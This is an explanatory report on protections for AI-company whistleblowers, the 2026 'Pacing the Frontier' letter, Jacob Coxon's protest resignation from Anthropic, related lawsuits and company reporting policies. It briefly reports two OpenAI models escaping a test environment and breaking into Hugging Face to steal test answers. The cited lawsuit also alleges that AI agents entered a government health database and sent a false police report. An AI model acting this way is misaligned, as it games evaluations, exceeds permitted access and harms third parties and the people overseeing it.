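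SB 315 will require large developers in Illinois to have annual independent audits from 2028. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger. New York and Illinois therefore protect some AI employees better than California does, although California has a section written specifically for them.

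In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who make these reports. It covers former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff, and puts the burden on the employer to justify its treatment of them. But it mainly covers breaches of EU law, so an employee with a purely scientific concern has to connect it to a duty in the AI Act. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool, but the directive may give her little help if her American employer fires her.

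The directive is the only one of these laws that protects some public disclosures. An employee may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so at once if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would probably ignore her report or expose her to retaliation. These rules resemble Richard De George's requirement to try other channels first, but they specify how long a whistleblower must wait. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, also protects public disclosures in some serious cases.

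The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Charles Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect them if they reported a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, to their managers, federal officials or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court if the department took too long. She could win her job back and receive twice her lost pay, and an arbitration agreement could not stop her from suing. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

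New York City is considering Menin's bill, Introduction 2605, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law, BKReader reported.

It is too early to judge how well the newer laws work. Kim's suit, the best-known by an AI employee over safety warnings, relies on older laws. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders would not normally hear of them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports each year.

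### The same warning made in three ways

Suppose two employees of a large frontier developer in California see test results in which a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model in a week. One employee is a safety evaluator who ran the tests. The other is a pretraining engineer who works on the model's initial training and has no responsibility for safety. Both reasonably believe that the release could lead to hundreds of deaths.

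| Who gives the warning, and to whom | If the company has broken no law | If it has also skipped a test its published framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, to the attorney general | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect her |
| The engineer, to her manager | Neither law protects her | Section 1102.5 protects her |
| Either of them, on social media | Neither law protects her | Neither law protects her |

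The company can fire the engineer for telling her manager only that the model is too dangerous to release. Section 1102.5 protects her if she also says, with good reason to believe it, that the company skipped a test required by its framework, so it would help her to read the framework first. New York law would protect her even if she gave only the general warning, and the federal bill would extend that protection to every state.

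The evaluator might report to the attorney general on Monday, post her warning on Thursday and lose her job on Friday. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the post alone. It could probably prove this if it had always dismissed people for similar posts, but not if it had ignored such posts until someone wrote to the attorney general.

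## The Pacing the Frontier letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a public warning about catastrophe addressed to the US government. No American law protecting AI employees was written for such warnings, but the signatories had their employers' approval, and by the next day both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later he resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

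### One request to the government

The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared that this could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results, and wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

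A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

A copy of the signatory list saved late on July 28, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries. The list had grown to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Several people who had spoken up in earlier disputes also signed, among them Jan Leike, William Saunders and Todor Markov, who had all left OpenAI and now worked at Anthropic.

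Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The last figure is the least reliable, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google, which employs far more people than the table suggests. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one leading American developer missing from the list.

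People with very different views could sign because the text asked only for preparation. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

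Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, objected that this breadth made the letter less candid. The letter opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He wanted the signatories to ask for an option to "stop". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought far fewer people would have signed it. He was probably right, given how many signatories opposed a pause.

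### A letter the chief executive signed

Most of the letter's signatories were not dissenting from their employers. They accused nobody and asked the government to act. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. The reader doubted that this letter would change government policy.

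Some of the signatories' 70 comments were much more critical. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans that nobody knew how to control. She called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Their signed comments count as dissent, even though the letter itself does not, because they criticised work their own employers were doing at the time.

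A letter that managers have endorsed is a poor test of how much criticism they will tolerate. Staff could safely say that the whole industry was moving too fast, since their leaders were saying it too, but few publicly asked their own company to stop. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24 percent) withheld their names, compared with 46 percent for the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which OpenAI had not endorsed. Some may have wanted to hide their names from strangers on the internet rather than from their managers. An endorsement can also put pressure on staff to sign, but about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not, so any such pressure was not very effective.

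Critics suspected that the companies wanted rules to hold back smaller competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products were. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. He is a software engineer at Google and has little to gain from shutting out competitors. His answer is convincing about people like him, but it doesn't show why executives supported the letter.

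### Coxon's charges

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, a model's initial training. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never spoken publicly about his fears before. He resigned on September 8 and published seven posts on X that day, announcing his resignation in the first. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

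Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. Anthropic was founded on much the same argument, and Coxon treated it as the company's main fault.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog, quotes several of the other posts. Coxon accused executives of choosing their words to "sound sensible" in the press while admitting in private that they were afraid. He did not think that the decision to build superintelligence should be made inside a private company. Preventing disaster, he added, might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

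His interviews were more measured. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. According to Zeteo, he said on CNN that today's models scared him less than the prospect of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent".

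The interviews show that Coxon thought taking part in the race was irresponsible even if a company followed its own safety rules. A reader who saw only his first post could reasonably think instead that he had watched Anthropic break its rules. His charge is serious, but it rests on a judgement about where the race will lead, and he had no document that could prove it.

His charge against OpenAI's staff was the less fair of the two, because it covered thousands of people, at least 350 of whom had just signed a letter about the dangers of automated AI research. But he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so he had a better basis for judging its culture than Anthropic's.

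In his interview with Mills, Coxon did not describe making an internal complaint before he left. He had tried collective action by signing the July letter, and his managers already accepted much of his argument. He resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest and forfeited all of them, weeks before the company was expected to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

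### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread, saying he was writing in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he wrote. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could only "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly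 accurate".

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. Their posts are better evidence than the July letter of what Anthropic's staff are allowed to say in public, because they wrote the posts themselves and were agreeing with a man who had just accused their employer. But Hubinger defended the company's intentions, Marks was describing AI developers in general, and neither called on Anthropic to stop training models.

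Their agreement supports Coxon's description of what people at Anthropic believe. It is weaker evidence that the belief is true, because the three men worked at the same company, saw much of the same evidence and probably influenced each other. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced systems. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger was much more worried than the typical respondent.

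Senior people at OpenAI were also alarmed. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board the day after Coxon's posts. If anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

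Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to use fear to market Anthropic before its share sale. The second theory is hard to reconcile with what he wrote. Saying that a product could be powerful enough to end the world might impress some investors, but admitting that the company has no plan to control it should worry them. Researchers like Hubinger had also been giving such estimates for years before Anthropic had shares to sell to the public.

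Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found the replies from Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. He pointed out that former employees had made claims like Coxon's before, but the replies came from people who still worked there. Given that, it is fair to ask Hubinger and Marks why they continue. Coxon had already described Anthropic's usual answer, which is that a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped.

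### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. On September 12 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he shared Coxon's concern about AI systems that improve themselves, "including at Anthropic". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon thought that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei also proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and let outside evaluators watch. That would leave the decision with a private company that Coxon did not trust to make it. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

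That is a little too harsh, because when a chief executive admits a danger on television, the company has a harder time denying it later and critics can quote him in court. But the admission also protects the company from the kind of exposure that hurt OpenAI in 2024, when reporters could show that Altman had signed papers he said he knew nothing about. Reporters could not catch Amodei hiding the risk because he had just discussed it on CNN.

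### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Coxon's posts were unusually direct for a resignation from Anthropic. On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, had posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril", but he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. The letter ended with a poem by William Stafford, and Sharma planned to study poetry, according to *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*.

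In a hostile newsletter post, *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, Bartee called Sharma's letter self-serving because Sharma hinted at danger without disclosing what the company did in private. A confidentiality agreement could explain why Sharma gave no details of Anthropic's work, but it does not fully explain his vagueness. Coxon said whom he was accusing, of what, and what he wanted done, without revealing a trade secret.

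Sharma was also better placed than Coxon to know about a failed safeguard. His team researched how to stop people from misusing Claude, for example to make biological weapons, so he may well have been one of the employees whose reports of catastrophic risk California's SB 53 protects. Such reports are confidential, so he could have sent one to the attorney general before leaving without the public knowing. His letter gives no reason to think that he did, but its vagueness doesn't rule it out.

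### Was Coxon a whistleblower?

Mills's headline called Coxon an "Anthropic whistleblower". He meets most of the broad definition of the term, since he was a member of the organisation, he warned of a serious danger, and the people who read his posts included legislators able to act on it. It is less clear that he disclosed anything. Amodei had said the year before that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Coxon and Amodei had both signed the July letter, and Anthropic itself had announced its models' break-ins.

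Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private is the best candidate for a disclosure. If true, it would mean that companies had misled the public about how frightened their leaders were. Marks's remark about senior employees gives the claim some support, but outsiders cannot check what executives say in private unless someone produces a message or testifies about a meeting. paddo argues that Hubinger's public estimate turned the resignation into a disclosure, but by then the information was coming from Hubinger rather than Coxon.

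"Protest resignation" is therefore the more accurate label. People expect a whistleblower to bring evidence of hidden misconduct, so calling Coxon one invites them to dismiss him when they find none, although his argument never depended on such evidence. Calling him a whistleblower would not have protected him legally, since neither SB 53 nor California's general ban on retaliation covers a post on X.

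### Disputes over his timeline and motives

Some critics said Coxon had exaggerated his experience. His first post mentioned three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", and a quick reader could miss that only a few months of that were at Anthropic. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, and other critics put his time there at six weeks. Coxon told Mills it was four months.

With a six-month wait for shares, Coxon must have started in early May to be two months short when he left on September 8. If he had started in early July, he would have been about four months short. If he had worked there for only six weeks, his first day would have been about July 28, the day his name appeared on the letter as an Anthropic employee, which is possible but unlikely. His own account fits both the letter and what he said about his shares. Whichever start date is right, he left before receiving any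 shares.

Others suspected a coordinated campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He had evidently spoken to a reporter in advance and may have told some allies too. People who want attention for an announcement normally do this, including companies launching products, and it doesn't affect whether the announcement is true.

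Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon did suggest a remedy, a temporary ban, but only governments could impose it, so a worried reader could do little more than write to a legislator.

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI. Sharma's letter had drawn roughly a million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. By September, most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and 77 percent of respondents in one poll were worried about electricity prices. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade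 can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's higher view count is no reason to trust him more than Sharma. paddo attributes more of the attention to the replies from Coxon's colleagues. Both explanations are plausible, and Hubinger's reply would probably have attracted less notice in a calmer year.

### The response in Congress

The July letter had already won some political support. On August 4 Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", more than the signatories had requested. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on September 3, the lawmakers who sponsored three state AI safety laws called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot".

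On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders suggested banning superintelligent AI (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Coxon resigned five days later and so did not inspire the proposal. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on September 23. It would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

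Coxon may have had more effect on people not already convinced. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the posts. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which could call AI executives to testify, so his alarm may have mattered more than Sanders's agreement.

Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers announced in advance were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Coxon was not among them. Someone who had investigated a particular incident could tell senators more than he could about what had gone wrong. But a private briefing is much weaker than a hearing with sworn witnesses, because senators cannot use it to make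 a company answer questions.

### Two lawsuits over the pace of AI

AI companies faced two lawsuits within four months of the letter, one for allegedly agreeing to slow down and the other for failing to stop. In September, the plaintiffs in the first, an antitrust case, claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had illegally coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Associated Press report in Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). On this theory, customers get worse products than they would if the companies competed freely.

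Several signatories of the July letter had anticipated this problem. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned them too. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to let it defend the ban on the grounds that competition itself was dangerous.

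The letter should be fairly safe under antitrust law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly petition the government, even for measures that would restrict competition. A private agreement to train models more slowly would have no such protection. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, took more legal risk when he commented that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. His company is not one of the four, and designing a mechanism is not the same as agreeing to use it, but a plaintiff's lawyer might still try to use the comment.

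An agreement will be hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that summer, but each was investigating break-ins by its own models, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove a conspiracy. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

In November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of building systems they cannot understand or control. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "must be stopped" and cite incidents in which AI agents, acting without human direction, allegedly got into an Australian government health database and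 sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

They open their case with the companies' own admissions, quoting Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI, a Google DeepMind paper, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These are better sources for a lawsuit than Hubinger's or Marks's posts. A company can say that a researcher was speaking only for himself, but it cannot easily disown its chief executive's statements or a document it filed with a regulator.

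Besides showing danger, the nonprofits have to show that the companies' business practices are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent under California's Unfair Competition Law, and that they themselves have lost money or property. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet the loss requirement if it diverted staff time to fight the practice, which should help advocacy groups. The nonprofits will also have to persuade a judge to restrain an entire industry while legislators are still arguing about whether to do so.

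If either case reaches discovery, a court could check Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public.

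## The companies' own rules for dissent

Jacob Coxon could not have made much use of Anthropic's published reporting policy before he resigned, because it covers breaches of the company's safety framework and he had not seen any. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI has published a reporting policy that also covers a general worry that a model is dangerous, but reporting such a worry does not lead to a formal investigation.

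### What each company tells its staff to do

OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" in the Raising Concerns Policy it issued on January 12. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy and leaking to the media. Employees can report it to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm someone. Employees should normally raise such concerns in everyday discussions about research and product launches, but can escalate them to Compliance or the Integrity Line. They may also go straight to a regulator without telling the company.

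Anthropic's policy covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out how it tests and restricts its models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative. The officer was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, and reports about him went to its president. One Anthropic employee has explained online that staff write their report on an outside company's website and get a random password, which lets them return to exchange messages. They can use the site from a personal device, even after they leave Anthropic. The company also has an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements, which would have suited Coxon's concern better.

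Google DeepMind's staff follow Google's public code of conduct and several unpublished internal policies. Meta also keeps its full policy private and in mid-2026 was still writing rules for reports about AI. xAI has no public policy.

The table combines the companies' published policies with their answers to surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Google DeepMind's and xAI's answers come from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google DeepMind said in 2026 that nothing had changed, and xAI did not respond to that year's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

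| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Staff and contractors; in the EU, former staff too | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Employees only |
| On what? | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of its safety framework; a private policy covers other misconduct | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns | Lawbreaking |
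| Anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no technical safeguards described |
| Who handles it? | Compliance, with HR, legal or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or its audit committee, compliance or legal staff, and HR share oversight | Under the planned AI rules, the chief AI officer and two others | The compliance or legal department |
| Does the board see it? | Sometimes, if the matter is serious | No separate route found | A separate route exists for complaints about executives | No separate route found | No separate route found |
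| What about retaliation? | Banned; offenders may lose their jobs | Banned, with penalties | Banned, with penalties | Banned | Banned, but with no penalties described |
| Does it publish outcomes? | No | No | No | No | No |

Some survey answers described broader protections than the underlying documents do. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or accredited journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most protective answer. But OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies, and the institute later gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. Google DeepMind scored 10, but an employee there should read the internal policy before relying on that score to speak to a reporter.

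xAI's rules would have helped Devin Kim very little. His warnings that Grok could help people make weapons would have qualified only if he could connect them to a broken law, which is also his main difficulty in court.

### One report at OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's process is the best documented. Suppose that, two weeks before a model's planned release, a safety evaluator there believes her department head cut short a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. She reports him through the Integrity Line, and the company handles her report as an allegation of misconduct.

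1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, so she should hear by Wednesday.
2. Compliance or another team takes the case after checking for conflicts of interest. This should keep the department head's own staff off it. But every investigator works for OpenAI, so if she had accused the chief executive, they would all ultimately answer to him. The company "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, but doesn't have to.
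3. The investigator collects documents and interviews people. The Integrity Line hides her identity, but if only three people knew about the test, the department head may guess who reported him, as BART's managers did with their engineers.
4. The investigator decides whether anyone broke a law or policy, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The policy does not define the appropriate manager, who could be an executive who wanted the model released on time.
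5. She gets an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. By then the model may have been public for two weeks, because nothing in the policy delays a release.
6. For some kinds of complaint, the company may contact her 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation. A bad performance review six months later would come too late for that check.

Her report might never reach this process. The policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it counts an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. If she can't show that the department head acted deliberately, Compliance may treat her report as a safety concern. It would consult experts and ask whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. It could escalate the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude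 that the right people had already decided.

That test is sensible when experts disagree about a risk, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule them. It works badly when the complaint is that the right people are being reckless. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy offers no appeal. The policy also doesn't promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires for safety staff, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. AIWI adds that promises in a company policy usually give American employees no enforceable rights beyond what the law provides.

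### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI, which is hosted by the German nonprofit Whistleblower-Netzwerk, began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. The campaign demanded that companies publish their whistleblowing policies, then publish evidence of how well they work (Whistleblower-Netzwerk, 2025). At the time, only OpenAI had published its policy, a three-page document it released in October 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements.

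Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, and OpenAI's expanded 13-page version followed a month later. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so it is unclear how many of the changes AIWI caused.

When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why its policy was private, the company answered that the policy applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to take a job at xAI and legislators deciding whether the law needs to do more also have an interest in the policy. Large companies in other industries, including Siemens and Volkswagen, are much more open about their systems.

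None of the five companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. AIWI says many employees don't know their company's system exists until it is too late, but gives no figures. The best evidence would be an anonymous staff survey. The Future of Life Institute's standard of good practice includes one in which at least 70 percent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its record of the companies' conduct cites no such survey.

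Employees have some reason to be wary of reporting internally. According to AIWI, 75 percent of the whistleblowers in successful Securities and Exchange Commission cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 percent of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented. These figures describe different groups, so comparing them is only suggestive. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went only to the agency. Some gap is likely, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally.

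### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features. Seven outside experts also graded each company's governance and accountability as a whole.

| Company | Average score for whistleblowing policy | Governance and accountability grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C- |
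| OpenAI | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | F |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. Google almost matched Anthropic without publishing a full policy, because the institute gave credit for survey answers. The institute also gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for it. The graders were not detached observers either, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both the institute and the advocacy group Encode the year before, and Encode's founder was one of the seven experts. The more reliable findings are the large gaps, such as xAI's, and the failings that all the companies share, such as scoring 0 for measuring whether their systems work.

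A company's conduct can also differ from its written promises. Meta scored 10 for its ban on retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta can say she signed the agreement when she left, but a researcher thinking of reporting a concern there would probably still learn more from her case than from the policy.

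### Tweets, podcasts and interviews

Rules about speaking in public are mostly unwritten. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has described online how they seem to work at large companies. Staff need permission to appear on podcasts or speak to journalists on the record, and they get it partly because the company trusts them not to say something that leads to a hostile headline. Press offices often require the right to edit a podcast before it appears. In the researcher's view, giving an interview without permission is a much bigger offence than a provocative tweet, even one that goes viral.

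The researcher expected that someone who was too blunt in an interview would lose permission to give future ones, but not their job. The researcher could imagine an employee being fired for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to make inflammatory remarks. This is one person's impression, but it fits what happened to others. Alex Turner reports no punishment for criticising Google's Pentagon contract on X while he still worked there. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks also made their bleakest public comments about AI in posts on X.

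People who hear a researcher on a podcast may therefore get a calmer account than people who follow the same researcher on X. The Google DeepMind researcher acknowledged that listeners to one recent podcast might draw wrong conclusions, but thought audiences should expect anyone representing a large company to hold something back. A critic replied that a researcher who wants the world to stop building superintelligence, but can give interviews only if they never say so, is helping to mislead the public. The critic suggested that the researcher mention the view briefly and contest any warning that followed, so that senior managers would have to decide whether to forbid it.

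The researcher answered that press officers are paid to protect the company's image, so their rules reveal little about how it makes safety decisions. That is a fair point about the company, but listeners are still misled. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling them that their employer approved the interview and that they are leaving out some opinions.

### Review of research before publication

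Google tightened its review of sensitive research in 2020, the year Timnit Gebru lost her job. By 2025 commercial secrecy had become another reason to hold papers back. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. In December *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two researchers' departures. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

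A company can reasonably delay a paper that would show competitors how to build a better model, but delaying one because it makes the company's products look dangerous is harder to defend. Outsiders who never see the paper cannot tell which reason applied, but employees can, so it matters whether they are allowed to report it. The Future of Life Institute checked whether companies' policies protect staff who report that their company has suppressed safety results or deceived regulators, outside testers or the public. It gave Anthropic, Google and Meta 10 out of 10, and OpenAI 2.

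### Outside assessors

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders see some information previously limited to employees. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, Beth Barnes's testing organisation, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports themselves.

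In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms improve on what outside testers had before. Earlier in the year, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers needed its approval to publish what they found before a model's release. Google DeepMind published its own summaries of testers' findings and had the final say over them.

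METR used its new access to estimate, on November 5, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An employee who published the same finding might have breached her confidentiality agreement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers know how much of the evidence they can't check.

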